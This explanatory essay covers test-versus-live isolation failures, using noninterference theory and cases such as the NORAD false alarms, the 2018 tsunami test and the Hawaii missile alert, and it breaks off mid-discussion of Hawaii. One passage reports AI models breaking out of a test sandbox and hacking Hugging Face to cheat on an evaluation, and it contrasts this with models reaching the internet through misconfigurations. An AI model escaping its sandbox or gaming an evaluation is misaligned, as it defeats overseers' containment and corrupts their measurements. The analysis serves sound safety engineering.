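# Failures of isolation between test modes and live execution

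## Test modes, live execution and what isolation between them means

Isolating tests from live operation lets people exercise a system without acting on the world. A building manager who tests a fire alarm wants the bells to ring and the staff to walk down the stairs, but does not want the fire brigade to come. So the manager first phones the company that monitors the alarm and asks it to ignore the signal for an hour. Fire engines will come needlessly if the manager forgets to call, and they won't come to a real fire that evening if the company forgets to resume monitoring.

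A test mode is any state in which people exercise a system while trying to suppress its effects on the world, such as a drill, dry run or simulation. In live execution, people intend the outputs to take effect. Actuation separates the two. It is the step at which an output changes something outside the system, such as when a message goes out, an order reaches a stock exchange, a valve moves or a record disappears from a database. A leak is an unapproved effect of test activity on live execution. It can add an action, as when fire engines go out needlessly, or take one away, as when no one responds to a fire. People easily overlook a missing action because nothing visible happens at the time.

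### What a test shares with the live system

Tests differ in how much of the live system they use and in where they stop it from having real effects. A drill uses the real staff, and often their real consoles and telephone lines. Only the emergency is invented, and someone holds back the last step, such as sounding the siren or sending the public message. A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. It usually runs the real program on real data, often under the operator's own login, so a single condition in the code may be all that prevents the command from being carried out.

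In shadow mode, engineers feed new logic the same inputs that the live system receives and discard its outputs. A hardware-in-the-loop rig instead connects a real controller, such as an aircraft's flight computer, to a second computer that simulates the aircraft. A sandbox is an enclosed computing environment that should confine the effects of whatever runs inside it. It may share only a physical machine and a network cable with the live system, but even those can be enough to let effects escape.

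Sharing nothing between a test and live execution would prevent leaks, but the shared parts are usually the ones under test. A fire drill that used actors in place of a building's occupants would not show whether the occupants can find the stairs. According to the Hong Kong Observatory's *The Chernobyl accident*, the operators of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant wanted to find out in April 1986 whether their turbine had enough energy left after a shutdown to power the core cooling system until the emergency generator started. They could not have learned this by testing a different turbine.

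Cost is also a reason for tests to share parts with the live system. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an intelligence analyst, who can handle secret and ordinary material more cheaply on one desktop machine than on two. Duplicating equipment for tests is expensive too, and building a second copy of a power station is not feasible. So most tests use some part of the live system, and a test could affect the live system through any part they share.

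### Noninterference

The exact definition of isolation comes from computer security. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) starts from the flows of information that must not occur, whereas earlier methods started by tracing every flow that might. It describes a system by its users, its states, the commands that change its state and the outputs that each user sees. A history of the system is a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who issued it. One group of users does not interfere with another if, for every possible history, the second group sees exactly what it would have seen if all of the first group's commands had been removed.

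They had secrets in mind, but the definition carries over to tests almost word for word. Put test commands in place of the secret ones, and the live output in place of what the outsider sees:

> For every command sequence *w*, the live output of *w* equals the live output of *w* with all test commands removed.

The property must hold for every sequence, which makes it much stronger than a good safety record. A thousand drills without incident cover a thousand sequences, and one bad sequence that nobody has tried yet is enough to break the property. The equation also covers both kinds of leak, since either a missing alert or an extra one makes the two sides differ.

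It runs in one direction only. Test activity must not change live output, but live activity may change what happens in the test, and in shadow mode it has to. Goguen and Meseguer have a word for users in that position: "invisible", because they can see without being seen. (They reserve "isolated" for a stricter arrangement in which nothing flows in or out of the group.)

To apply the equation, an analyst must first decide what belongs to the system and what counts as its output. Goguen and Meseguer's model covers manual procedures as well as computers, so the staff of a control room can be part of the system, but it leaves out whatever users learn by other means. If a neighbour overhears a drill and calls the police, the equation detects the leak only if the analyst has included the neighbour in the system. The analyst must also decide whether timing counts as output. If a test on a shared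 machine slows the live program by a millisecond, the delay may matter on a trading system but does not on a fire alarm. Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* call the definition elegant but warn that it may be hard to apply to real-world systems and that it mostly concerns deterministic ones, in which the same commands always give the same result.

### A toy alert console

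For example, a console for sending emergency alerts might have three commands: *choose test*, *choose live* and *send*. The two *choose* commands set a mode selector, the switch that determines whether a command takes effect. *Send* transmits a real alert when the selector is at live, but only writes a line on a training screen when it is at test. A duty officer, who handles real emergencies, shares the console with a drill officer, who runs exercises, so every command from the drill officer counts as a test command. The selector starts at live. The live output is the number of real alerts the public has received.

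| What happens | Command sequence | Real alerts | Same sequence without the drill officer | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary drill, then an emergency | Drill: choose test. Drill: send. Drill: choose live. Duty: send. | 1 | Duty: send. | 1 |
| The drill officer forgets the selector | Drill: send. | 1 | (nothing) | 0 |
| An emergency interrupts the drill | Drill: choose test. Duty: send. | 0 | Duty: send. | 1 |
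| The two officers overlap | Drill: choose test. Duty: choose live. Drill: send. | 1 | Duty: choose live. | 0 |

The ordinary drill passes, and on most days nothing else happens. Every other row breaks the equation. Forgetting the selector is the obvious mistake, and in Hawaii in 2018 a drill did end in a real missile alert. An overlap between a drill and a real event is worse, because neither officer has been careless. The duty officer hears of trouble and sets the console to live to be ready. The drill officer, who chose test a moment ago, then presses *send* and issues a real alert.

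The maker of this console could still truthfully say that nothing sent in test mode reaches the public. Goguen and Meseguer give a conditional form of their definition, in which a command must have no effect only when the preceding commands meet some condition. The toy console satisfies a version of this, because *send* has no effect on the public whenever the most recent choice was test. But the guarantee holds only while the selector stays on test. It doesn't protect against somebody moving the selector, which is how every failure in the table except the forgotten one happens.

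One repair is to give each officer a separate selector and to fix the drill officer's at test. Nobody can check infinitely many sequences by hand to confirm that this works, but nobody has to. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which reduces the problem to checks on single commands. Call two states of the console alike if they agree on the alerts sent so far and on the position of the duty officer's selector. Then three facts are enough:

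- Alike states give the public the same output.
- A drill command always leaves the console in a state alike to the one before it.
- Any given command, applied to two alike states, leads to two alike states.

All of these hold for the repaired console, so by induction the equation holds for sequences of any length. On the original console, the drill officer's *choose test* fails the check on drill commands because it moves the one selector that the duty officer's alerts depend on.

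The repair needs something other than the selector to distinguish test commands from live ones. In the toy example, the login distinguishes them. If one person runs both drills and real alerts from the same login, only that person knows whether they meant a *send* as a test or a live alert, and an engineer has nothing in the console on which to base the rule.

### Letting results through

Taken strictly, noninterference would make testing pointless, because it allows only tests whose results never affect a live decision. Suppose a trial of new alert software reveals a fault, so the duty officer keeps the old version. The live output now differs from what it would have been without the trial, so isolation has failed under this definition, even though the trial did what its organisers wanted.

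Security engineers had already met this problem. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages bound for a network. Plain text arrives on one side, the message bodies pass through an encryption unit while the headers pass through a bypass, and the two are rejoined on the other side. The incoming side has to influence the outgoing side, or no message would get through, but the designer wants it to do so only through the encryption unit and the bypass. Rushby remarks that researchers had found plain noninterference "too draconian" for such cases, and credits the satisfactory fix to Haigh and Young's work in the mid-1980s.

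For tests, the named channel is the approval step, and a test may influence live execution only through it. This rule is awkward to express in the 1982 definition, which forbids tests from influencing live execution even through an intermediary. Rushby shows that the only way to satisfy the definition is to split the intermediary into two parts that never communicate. One part of the approval step would read the test reports, and the other would sign the releases without any knowledge of those reports.

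The repaired definition keeps the form of the equation but changes which commands the analyst removes. A test command now stays in the sequence if a chain of permitted influences leads from it, through later commands, to the live side. In a system with just these parts, the analyst removes the test commands that no approval follows. If the sequence is *test, approve*, both commands stay, and the live system may behave differently because of the test. If the sequence is *approve, test*, the analyst removes the test because the approval came before it, and the live system must behave as though the test had never happened.

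Eggert and colleagues analyze a small machine of this kind, whose output is a single bit that records whether a secret action has ever occurred. The intermediary sees the bit at once, but the outsider sees it only after the intermediary acts. Under the 1982 definition the machine is insecure, because the outsider sees 1 when the secret action is in the sequence and 0 when it is removed. The repaired definition keeps the secret action in the sequence, so the two outputs agree and the machine passes. They also show that a computer can check either definition on a finite-state system in polynomial time and produce a simple counterexample when the system fails.

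Rushby also derives a rule that an engineer can use without thinking about sequences. The engineer treats the system as a collection of storage locations and lists which ones each party can change and which ones each party can read. If the system enforces those lists, it is secure as long as live cannot read any location that test can change. Results travel from test to live through approval, which reads what test has written and writes to locations that live can read. The toy console breaks the rule at the shared selector and at the count of real alerts, which the drill officer's *send* raises whenever the selector is at live.

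In this theory, approval is a weaker safeguard than the word suggests. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediary must do is "a separate problem", and *A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (2014) makes the same complaint about the whole approach, which considers only whether the "plumbing" among the parts is correct. An official who signs everything unread satisfies the definition. So does one who approves the result of a single test. The definition then also allows the effects of every earlier test to reach the live system, because the analyst removes only the actions that no approval follows.

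Van der Meyden argues that Haigh and Young's definition, which Rushby adopts, permits some information flows that it should prohibit. In his example, two secret sources each have their own intermediary, and an outsider can work out which source acted first, although neither intermediary could have passed that on. The equivalent in testing would be two teams running trials under separate approvers, with the live system ending up dependent on the order of the trials, which neither approver knew. Van der Meyden's stronger definition prohibits such flows.

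*Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2016) lists several large projects that have formally verified policies of this type in separation kernels, the small operating-system cores that isolate programs running on the same machine. It also extends the theory to policies that change over time. Testing needs that extension because permissions often change during a maintenance window and then have to change back.

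For practical purposes, isolation means that nothing done in test mode changes what the live system does, except through an approved step.

### Four accidents and errors at the boundary

Plenty of disasters and near-disasters look like isolation failures and are something else. The difference matters because the remedies have little in common.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm in a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow reported the launch of an American missile, then another, and eventually five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command, reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles and took no action. High clouds above a missile base in Montana had probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors of the satellite on watch, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), who call this explanation a guess in *False alarm, nuclear danger*.

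That sequence contains no test commands, so removing test commands changes nothing and the equation holds. This was a false alarm in which a live system, in live mode, worked from bad input. Better separation between exercises and operations would not have helped Petrov. A second line of sight might have helped, and the following year the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the same missile fields from a different angle. If the five launches had come from a training scenario, the screen in the bunker could have looked the same, but the fault would have been one of isolation.

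Chernobyl is harder to classify, because the test itself destroyed the reactor. According to NEI Magazine, the plan was to reduce the reactor to about 30% of full power, isolate the emergency coolant injection system so that it would not start spuriously, and then trip the turbine. Each of these steps acts on a real plant. Removing them from the history of 26 April 1986 also removes the accident as it happened, so the equation fails badly.

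Yet no one had tried to suppress the test's effects on the reactor. The operators meant to act on the plant, so this was live execution with an experimental purpose, and there was no isolation to fail. Calling a procedure a test is no evidence that anyone has isolated it. The problem was that the experiment was dangerous. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, traces much of the danger to the reactor's design. Under some conditions, for instance, its emergency rods briefly increased the reaction in the lower part of the core as they began to drop. It adds that the operators had little or no experience of controlling the reactor in the state the test had brought it to.

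The same report contains a good example of a fidelity error, in which a model or simulation gives the wrong answer. The void coefficient measures how much the nuclear reaction speeds up or slows down when steam replaces water in a reactor's core. The design documents for this type of reactor gave a negative coefficient for both initial and steady conditions, meaning that more steam would slow the reaction. Studies made after the accident calculated a positive coefficient for the steady refuelling regime. A wrong figure in a design document causes harm only when people rely on it, and it reaches them through the intended channel. A dry run that lists ten files for deletion, followed by a live run that deletes ten thousand, is the same sort of error. The dry run was properly isolated, but its prediction was wrong and the person who approved the live run had no way of knowing.

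In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, 2026). Test activity changed a live system without approval, so by the equation this is a loss of isolation, and a serious one.

A breakout still deserves its own name because the path from test to live has a different origin. Goguen and Meseguer point out that a designer must verify separately that the design satisfies the policy and that the running code satisfies the design. In an ordinary isolation failure, the system as people had set it up already contained a path from test to live, and ordinary commands followed it. In a breakout, the barrier would have stopped ordinary commands, but the software under test worked its way past it. Anthropic's *Investigating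 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) draws this contrast between the OpenAI case and incidents in which Anthropic's own models reached the internet through a path that a misconfiguration had left open.

An inventory of connections made before the test can find an open path, but not a flaw that nobody knows about. The distinction between the two depends on what runs in the sandbox, since one that is secure enough for a simple program may not be for a capable AI model. Whoever builds a sandbox therefore has to judge in advance what will run inside it.

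### The routes a leak can take

Rushby's rule about storage locations is a good guide to where ordinary leaks come from. In most cases, the live side reads something that the test side can change or has changed.

Isolation can fail at the mode label, which marks a message or command as test or live. The label can be lost on the way, or the recipient may not notice it. Isolation can also fail at the mode selector, as on the toy console. Another source of failure is dormant code, which is still present in a live system although nobody intends it to run there. A reused setting or a partial update can reactivate it, and in 2012 discarded code at the trading firm Knight Capital traded real shares. Test software can also act on the live system if it holds live credentials, meaning passwords, tokens or addresses that give a process that access, even if its screen shows test mode. Finally, settings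 can outlast the test that needed them, as with the fire alarm that the monitoring staff are still ignoring in the evening.

An engineer listing the ways isolation can fail is most likely to miss false belief. A person or an AI model that mistakes the live system for a simulation will do things to it that would be harmless in a simulation. This can happen even when every label, switch and password is in order.

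## Test messages taken for real ones

Test messages often use the same lines and format as real warnings, so the mode label may be the only difference between them. If the label is missing, the receiver must use other evidence to decide whether the emergency is real, sometimes within minutes.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain site in Colorado had scheduled a test of new attack-warning software that month, using an offline backup system to simulate World War III. The simulated missiles should have stayed on the backup. But the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that test data also went to the operational side of the computer system for three minutes.

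The warning system automatically passed the false attack on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it would a real one, according to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which the White House aide William Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell from the display that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. An officer at the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war, without the president on board.

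Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, noticed anomalies within a minute because they had two sources of information. Some satellites and radars sent their data straight to the command posts as well as to NORAD, which then sent out its own analysis (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). On 9 November NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected nothing to match.

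According to Brown, the conference dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation says eight minutes passed between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way, so the two figures may cover different intervals.

The comparison worked because the simulated missiles had entered the system downstream of the sensors. If someone had fed the simulation into the sensors' own data, both sources would have shown the same false missiles.

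How the data entered the live system is still uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular account that a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. The National Security Archive calls press reports of a wrong tape a distortion, and says that software testing NORAD's computers with a simulated attack "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". In a cable at the time, the State Department also denied operator error, though it mentioned that part of a test tape had been mistakenly transmitted. A tape may well have been involved, but it is doubtful that somebody loaded the wrong one.

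A review board, similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, spent four months on the question. In the letter accompanying its report, Hartinger (1980), the general in command, wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the exact failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, so the wrong-tape story is much more definite than his account. A request to declassify the report was still pending in 2012.

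Brown nevertheless assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again. Anyone connecting the test computer to the main system now had to coordinate in advance and warn everyone concerned. This rule required people to be told about a test but did not change the test data itself. NORAD officers had earlier recommended a separate computer for testing, but their request failed for lack of funds.

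Four months after the alarm, test data reached NORAD as real data twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) covers both cases. On 5 March 1980, engineers were running simulations at PAVE PAWS West, a new radar site, not yet operational, for detecting missiles launched from submarines. The first two runs went well, but in the third the radar's computer classed one simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD, which convened a conference about a minute later. This time the error arose at the sensor, so checking that radar's own data would not have exposed it. People recognized the mistake at once because they knew the site was not operational, and a NORAD general was monitoring the test.

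The organisers of the next day's test, of a warning satellite's data links, took more care. They notified all participants 72 hours ahead, switched on test lights in NORAD's command centre and set up an open voice line. But a switch at a ground station in Australia was then set to the wrong position, and test data went out as real. The Joint Chiefs' memo attributes the error to the operator in Australia. A memo by William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, attributes it to an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, who ordered the wrong position.

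The data leaked, but no military forces reacted on either day because of the advance warnings. The warnings also meant that a report of a real launch arriving during the test would have been disbelieved too.

### Filler in the format of a warning

The alerts of June 1980 began with messages that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts so that they could check their lines were working. Nobody thought of these messages as a simulation. Hart and Goldwater report that they had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the numbers of missiles. In effect, the zeros marked the messages as tests.

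Early on 3 June, an integrated circuit in the multiplexer that put NORAD's results into message form began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. In the common binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by one bit, so a very small fault can change a count of 0 missiles to 2, or to 200 if it affects a different digit. The sensors and the main computer worked without error throughout, according to testimony in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981).

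At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC staff phoned NORAD, where staff had no sign of a launch. They could not have spotted the false numbers because they had no way to see what NORAD was transmitting. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

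The command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts had different numbers. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), mentions sudden counts such as 200 and 2,000. If the circuit had failed less erratically and sent every post the same plausible number, the only clue would have been the lack of sensor detections.

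The Pentagon's duty officer tried to end the incident by calling a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Such a conference normally included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

NORAD then tried to reproduce the error by running its system in the same configuration as on 3 June, and succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June. False missiles appeared again at SAC and the Pentagon, and the bomber crews started their engines for the second time in four days. They would not have done so without the diagnostic test, so this was a leak in the exact sense, as well as a hardware fault. The command posts were by then on a continuous telephone conference, according to the National Security Archive, but SAC's duty officer still had an instruction to alert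 the bombers on any indication of an attack.

Some doubt remains about the circuit too. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. The Archive suggests that only later attempts to reproduce the fault were unsuccessful, which would fit with the successful attempt on 6 June. The Pentagon's outside experts thought it highly probable that the circuit was the source.

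GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists the repairs. NORAD replaced the blank warnings with standard communications test messages, so a stray digit in the filler could no longer produce a missile count. It added programs that traced each message through every stage of preparation to check that the output matched the input. NORAD staff also got a display of outgoing messages, and a warning could now go out only after NORAD's commander released it.

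Hart and Goldwater also list a cyclic redundancy check among the repairs. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If something has altered the message on the way, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. The number has to be calculated before an error can enter the message, because a device that turns a 0 into a 2 and then calculates the number will produce a message that passes.

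After the leak of November 1979, NORAD got the separate test computer it had previously failed to obtain. It built an offsite test facility in Colorado Springs for $16 million, with computers that did the same job as those in the mountain. Hart and Goldwater describe the facility as electrically and physically separate from the live site and say it began initial operation on 29 September 1980. The approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. GAO concluded that false alerts from test data should not recur, because testing no longer took place on the live system. Physical separation is a general remedy with drawbacks, but here it removed the need to label software tests. Line checks still needed labels because they have to use the real lines.

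### Labels for machines to read

NORAD's officers had a few minutes and several sources of data to check whether a warning was real, but a phone app that passes on tsunami warnings may have only the message. Modern alert formats therefore put the test label in a fixed place where a program can find it.

The Common Alerting Protocol, an international standard for public warnings, requires every message to have a status field with one of five values:

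- *Actual*: everyone to whom the message is addressed should act on it.
- *Exercise*: only the designated participants in an exercise should act on it.
- *System*: the message supports the internal functions of the alert network.
- *Test*: the message is for technical testing, and all recipients should disregard it.
- *Draft*: the message is a template or an early version, and nobody should act on it in its current form.

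NORAD's filler would belong under *System*. A yes-or-no label could not distinguish *Exercise* from *Test*. The distinction matters because a drill needs some people to respond. If an organiser marks a drill message as *Test*, the rescue crews meant to practise may rightly ignore it.

The US National Weather Service uses its own label, the first letter of a coded line called the Valid Time Event Code. The letter is O for an operational message, T for a test, E for an experimental product, or X for an experimental code in an operational message. A program that treats everything except O as harmless would therefore discard real warnings.

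A correctly labelled test of a tsunami warning still contains the codes for "tsunami" and "warning", because a test without them would not exercise the software that handles tsunami warnings. A program that looks for those codes but skips the first letter, which marks the message as a test, will treat every test as an emergency. The same can happen with the Common Alerting Protocol if a program reads the hazard description but ignores the status field. A message's wording can also contradict its label, as in Hawaii in 2018, when a drill message included the words "This is not a drill".

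### The tsunami test of February 2018

At about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on 6 February 2018, the National Tsunami Warning Center, part of the Weather Service, sent a routine monthly test. People along the East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean then received a tsunami warning on their phones. The Weather Service told NPR (2018) that at least one private company had released the test as an official warning. AccuWeather, a commercial forecaster, was one company that did so.

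Joanne Sosangelis, who lives near the New Jersey shore, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that after a tsunami alert she wondered whether she could drive west fast enough (*Tsunami alert startles Jersey Shore, East and Gulf Coasts*, 2018). Then, like the officers at SAC, she looked for a second source. She noticed that there were no sirens or other alerts, and found a statement on her weather app that the alert was a test.

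The Weather Service said its investigation had confirmed that the message was coded as a test, and that it was working with companies to find out why some systems had not recognized the coding. It also said it had not distributed the test through any of its own channels, according to The Texas Tribune's *National Weather Service, AccuWeather trade blame for false tsunami warning* (2018).

AccuWeather (2018) replied around midday that the word "TEST" appeared in the header, but that the machine-readable codes were those of a real warning. It said its software scanned the whole message because a tsunami can arrive within minutes of a warning. It added that its chief executive had written to the Weather Service in October 2014, after an earlier test set off alerts, that the two existing test marks, in the header and the event code, were "a less than perfect system".

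That evening AccuWeather (2018) gave a somewhat different account. It said that the codes conflicted, with one element indicating a real warning and another indicating that the message might be a test, so its system "defaulted to the interpretation to save lives". It also said that users who clicked on the alert saw that it was a test, that the Weather Service's own website had carried the warning without a test mark, and that The Weather Channel and some television stations had made the same mistake.

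The two sides may have been describing the same line of code. If the first letter was T and the later codes stood for a tsunami warning, the Weather Service was right that it had coded a test and AccuWeather was right that one element indicated a real warning. This is a guess, because AccuWeather did not name the conflicting elements. Its second statement is easier to reconcile with the Weather Service's account than its first, but in it AccuWeather effectively admitted that its software had found some sign of a test and sent the warning anyway. If several companies misread the same message, though, the format was probably at least partly to blame.

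Without conceding the point, the Weather Service proposed new codes for tsunami tests in August 2018 to eliminate the possibility that tests go out as real warnings (National Weather Service, *Soliciting Comments through September 26, 2018, on Changes to VTEC*, 2018). The changes took effect in April 2019. The National Weather Service's *National Tsunami Warning Center Routine Communications Tests* (2022) explains that test codes still begin with T and that the event tracking number, which identifies each event, is now an additional safeguard. A revised directive, the National Weather Service's *Text Product Formats and Codes* (2019), added steps for staff to take when a third party sends out a test alert by mistake. In its notice for a test in June 2026, the National Weather Service (2026) said that apps and other third parties should not pass the messages to the public.

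### Real or test by default

As AccuWeather's defence shows, the designers of every receiver have to decide in advance what the program should do with a message whose label is missing or contradictory.

How a receiver should treat an unlabelled message depends partly on what senders normally label. If they label only tests, the receiver will take a test that loses its label for a real warning and raise a false alarm. If they label only real messages, the receiver will take a real warning that loses its label for a test, and nobody will hear it. If they label both, as in the Common Alerting Protocol, a missing label is evidence of a fault, and the receiver can reject the message and ask for another. Labelling both is best when there is time to ask, but there may not be time before a tsunami, so the receiver still needs a rule for unlabelled messages.

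Suppose that an unlabelled message has a probability *p* of being real. Let *M* be the harm from ignoring a real message and *F* the harm from acting on a test. Counting the message as real does less harm on average when

> *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

A warning centre that sends a test every month and a real warning once in fifty years sends 600 tests for each real warning. If the label is equally likely to fail on any message, treating unlabelled messages as real is the better rule only when a missed warning does more than 600 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true for a tsunami that could kill thousands of people. But the harm of a false alarm includes both half an hour of fright and the fact that people become a little less likely to run when the next warning comes.

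For share orders, it is usually safer to treat an unclear message as a test. A trader whose order fails can see that it has failed and send it again, though the price may have changed. An accidental trade may be impossible to undo, and a program can send thousands of test orders before anyone notices. In an industrial control system, the safer default depends on the command.

| Message without a valid label | Cost of counting it as real | Cost of counting it as a test |
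|---|---|---|
| Tsunami warning | A needless evacuation, and less trust in the next warning | People stay on the beach |
| Order to buy shares | The firm buys shares that it did not want, perhaps many times over | The firm misses a trade or makes it late |
| Command to open a valve | Steam or chemicals may flow into a pipe that someone is repairing | The process waits until an operator repeats the command |
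| Command to shut down in an emergency | The plant loses some production | The plant keeps running in a dangerous state |

Mistaking a test for a real warning is also easier to discover than the reverse. When AccuWeather's software treated a test as real, people all along the coast knew within minutes, and new codes were in use fourteen months later. Software that discarded unlabelled messages as tests could do so for years without anyone noticing, because most of them would be tests, and its first visible error might come during a tsunami.

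A receiver can also take a small, reversible step at once and look for a second source before doing anything more. NORAD's conferences worked this way. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Four went on to a threat assessment, and none reached the level that includes the president. They also defend SAC's decision to send crews to the bombers in June 1980, because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and starting the engines did not commit anyone to a strike.

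Even so, SAC changed its procedure so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The check made another mistaken alert less likely, but it took up some of the few minutes the bombers had to escape.

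## Drills and real alerts run from the same console

A label on a message helps the recipient, but a sender who runs drills and emergencies from one console relies on a mode selector to determine whether the next command takes effect. Sharing a console lets staff practise on the screens they will use in an emergency, and saves the agency from buying and maintaining a second set. But the practice also teaches staff to make, quickly and without much thought, the same few clicks that could alarm a whole state.

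The typical accident is what the cognitive scientist Donald Norman called a mode error, in which someone performs an action that is right for one mode while the system is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is a mild example. Norman classed mode errors as slips, in which a person intends the right thing but does something else. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention rests on a false belief. Slips and mistakes can look identical to an observer, as they did in Hawaii on 13 January 2018.

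### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

In 2017 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began drilling for a ballistic missile attack. Wiley (2018) describes the procedure in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sets technical rules for the US alerting systems. A drill began with a call from a colleague pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch. It ended when a warning officer sent a test message to a gateway run by FEMA, the federal emergency agency, where the message was supposed to stop.

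*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), a retired general's report for the state, includes the checklist for the drill. Sounding the sirens, calling the counties, cutting the building's mains power and closing its steel doors are all marked "Simulated", but activating the Emergency Alert System is marked "Actual". So the officers actually logged in to the alerting software and sent something, and their choice from a menu decided whether the public received it.

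The midnight shift ran the drill without trouble in the early hours of 13 January. The midnight supervisor then decided to repeat it without notice at the 8:00 shift change, to give the day shift practice at a difficult time. The midnight supervisor mentioned the plan to the incoming day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the departing officers and so was not in the watch centre to oversee it.

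At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the watch centre and played a recording, which three warning officers heard over a speakerphone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle used wording from a real alert, including the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer pretended to sound the sirens and called out that it was done. The officer at the alerting terminal opened a drop-down menu that offered both a test missile alert and a real one, and chose the real one. A prompt read "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes.

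The table follows Wiley's timeline. Oliveira's differs by a minute in places.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Phones, radios and televisions across Hawaii carried a warning of an incoming missile, which ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounded. This was the first sign in the watch centre that the alert was live. |
| 8:09 | The agency's director told the governor that the alert was false. |
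| 8:10 | The director told Pacific Command, which already knew, that there had been no launch. The agency also told the Honolulu police. |
| 8:12 | The agency cancelled further transmission of the alert. |
| 8:13 | Staff began calling county agencies and broadcasters, while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines. |
| 8:20 | The agency posted on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat. |
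| 8:24 | The governor repeated the post. He had not known his Twitter password. |
| 8:27 | Staff met to discuss a correction through the alerting systems themselves. |
| 8:30 | They phoned FEMA to ask which message code to use. |
| 8:31 | An official logged in and started to write the correction. |
| 8:45 | The correction went out to phones, radios and televisions. |

During Hawaii's false missile alert, some people who looked for a second source found false confirmation. A duty officer at the Pearl Harbor base sounded its sirens because of the alert, without first making the required check with the next level of command, according to testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025). The sirens therefore seemed to confirm the alert independently, although they were a response to it. A member of Congress also recalled a television banner that read "PACOM confirms",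 referring to Pacific Command.

### Why no correction was ready

The staff used the alerting software's cancel command within five minutes. This stopped the alert from reaching more phones, but it didn't recall the alert from phones that had already received it or send an all-clear, so most people saw no change.

The agency had no message ready for a false alert because, Wiley says, it had not expected to send one. The last part of the checklist covered standing down after a real launch, if Pacific Command decided that the missile would miss or if the expected time of impact passed. Drills ended after step 7 of 20, before reaching that part. The agency's planners had already noticed that an all-clear was missing, and Oliveira concluded that the delay would not have happened if the agency had written one in the preceding two months. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Hawaii's Emergency Warning Agency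 Needs an Overhaul* (2018) reports that a separate state review found the agency had broken its own protocols by starting missile drills without a plan to cancel an alert.

Of the 38 minutes, 20 passed before the staff met to discuss a correction. They spent another 4 choosing the code and 14 writing and sending the message. The call to FEMA was unnecessary because the state agency already had the authority to send a correction, according to an inspector general's report described by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. A prepared message and a clear rule about who could send it would have removed most of the delay, whatever had caused the alert.

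### A wrong click or a wrong belief

On the day of the alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) attributed it to human error. According to the early account, the officer had meant to send the test but picked the wrong item from the menu. In a written statement that emerged later, the officer said they had heard "This is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", believed that a missile was coming, and sent the live alert on purpose.

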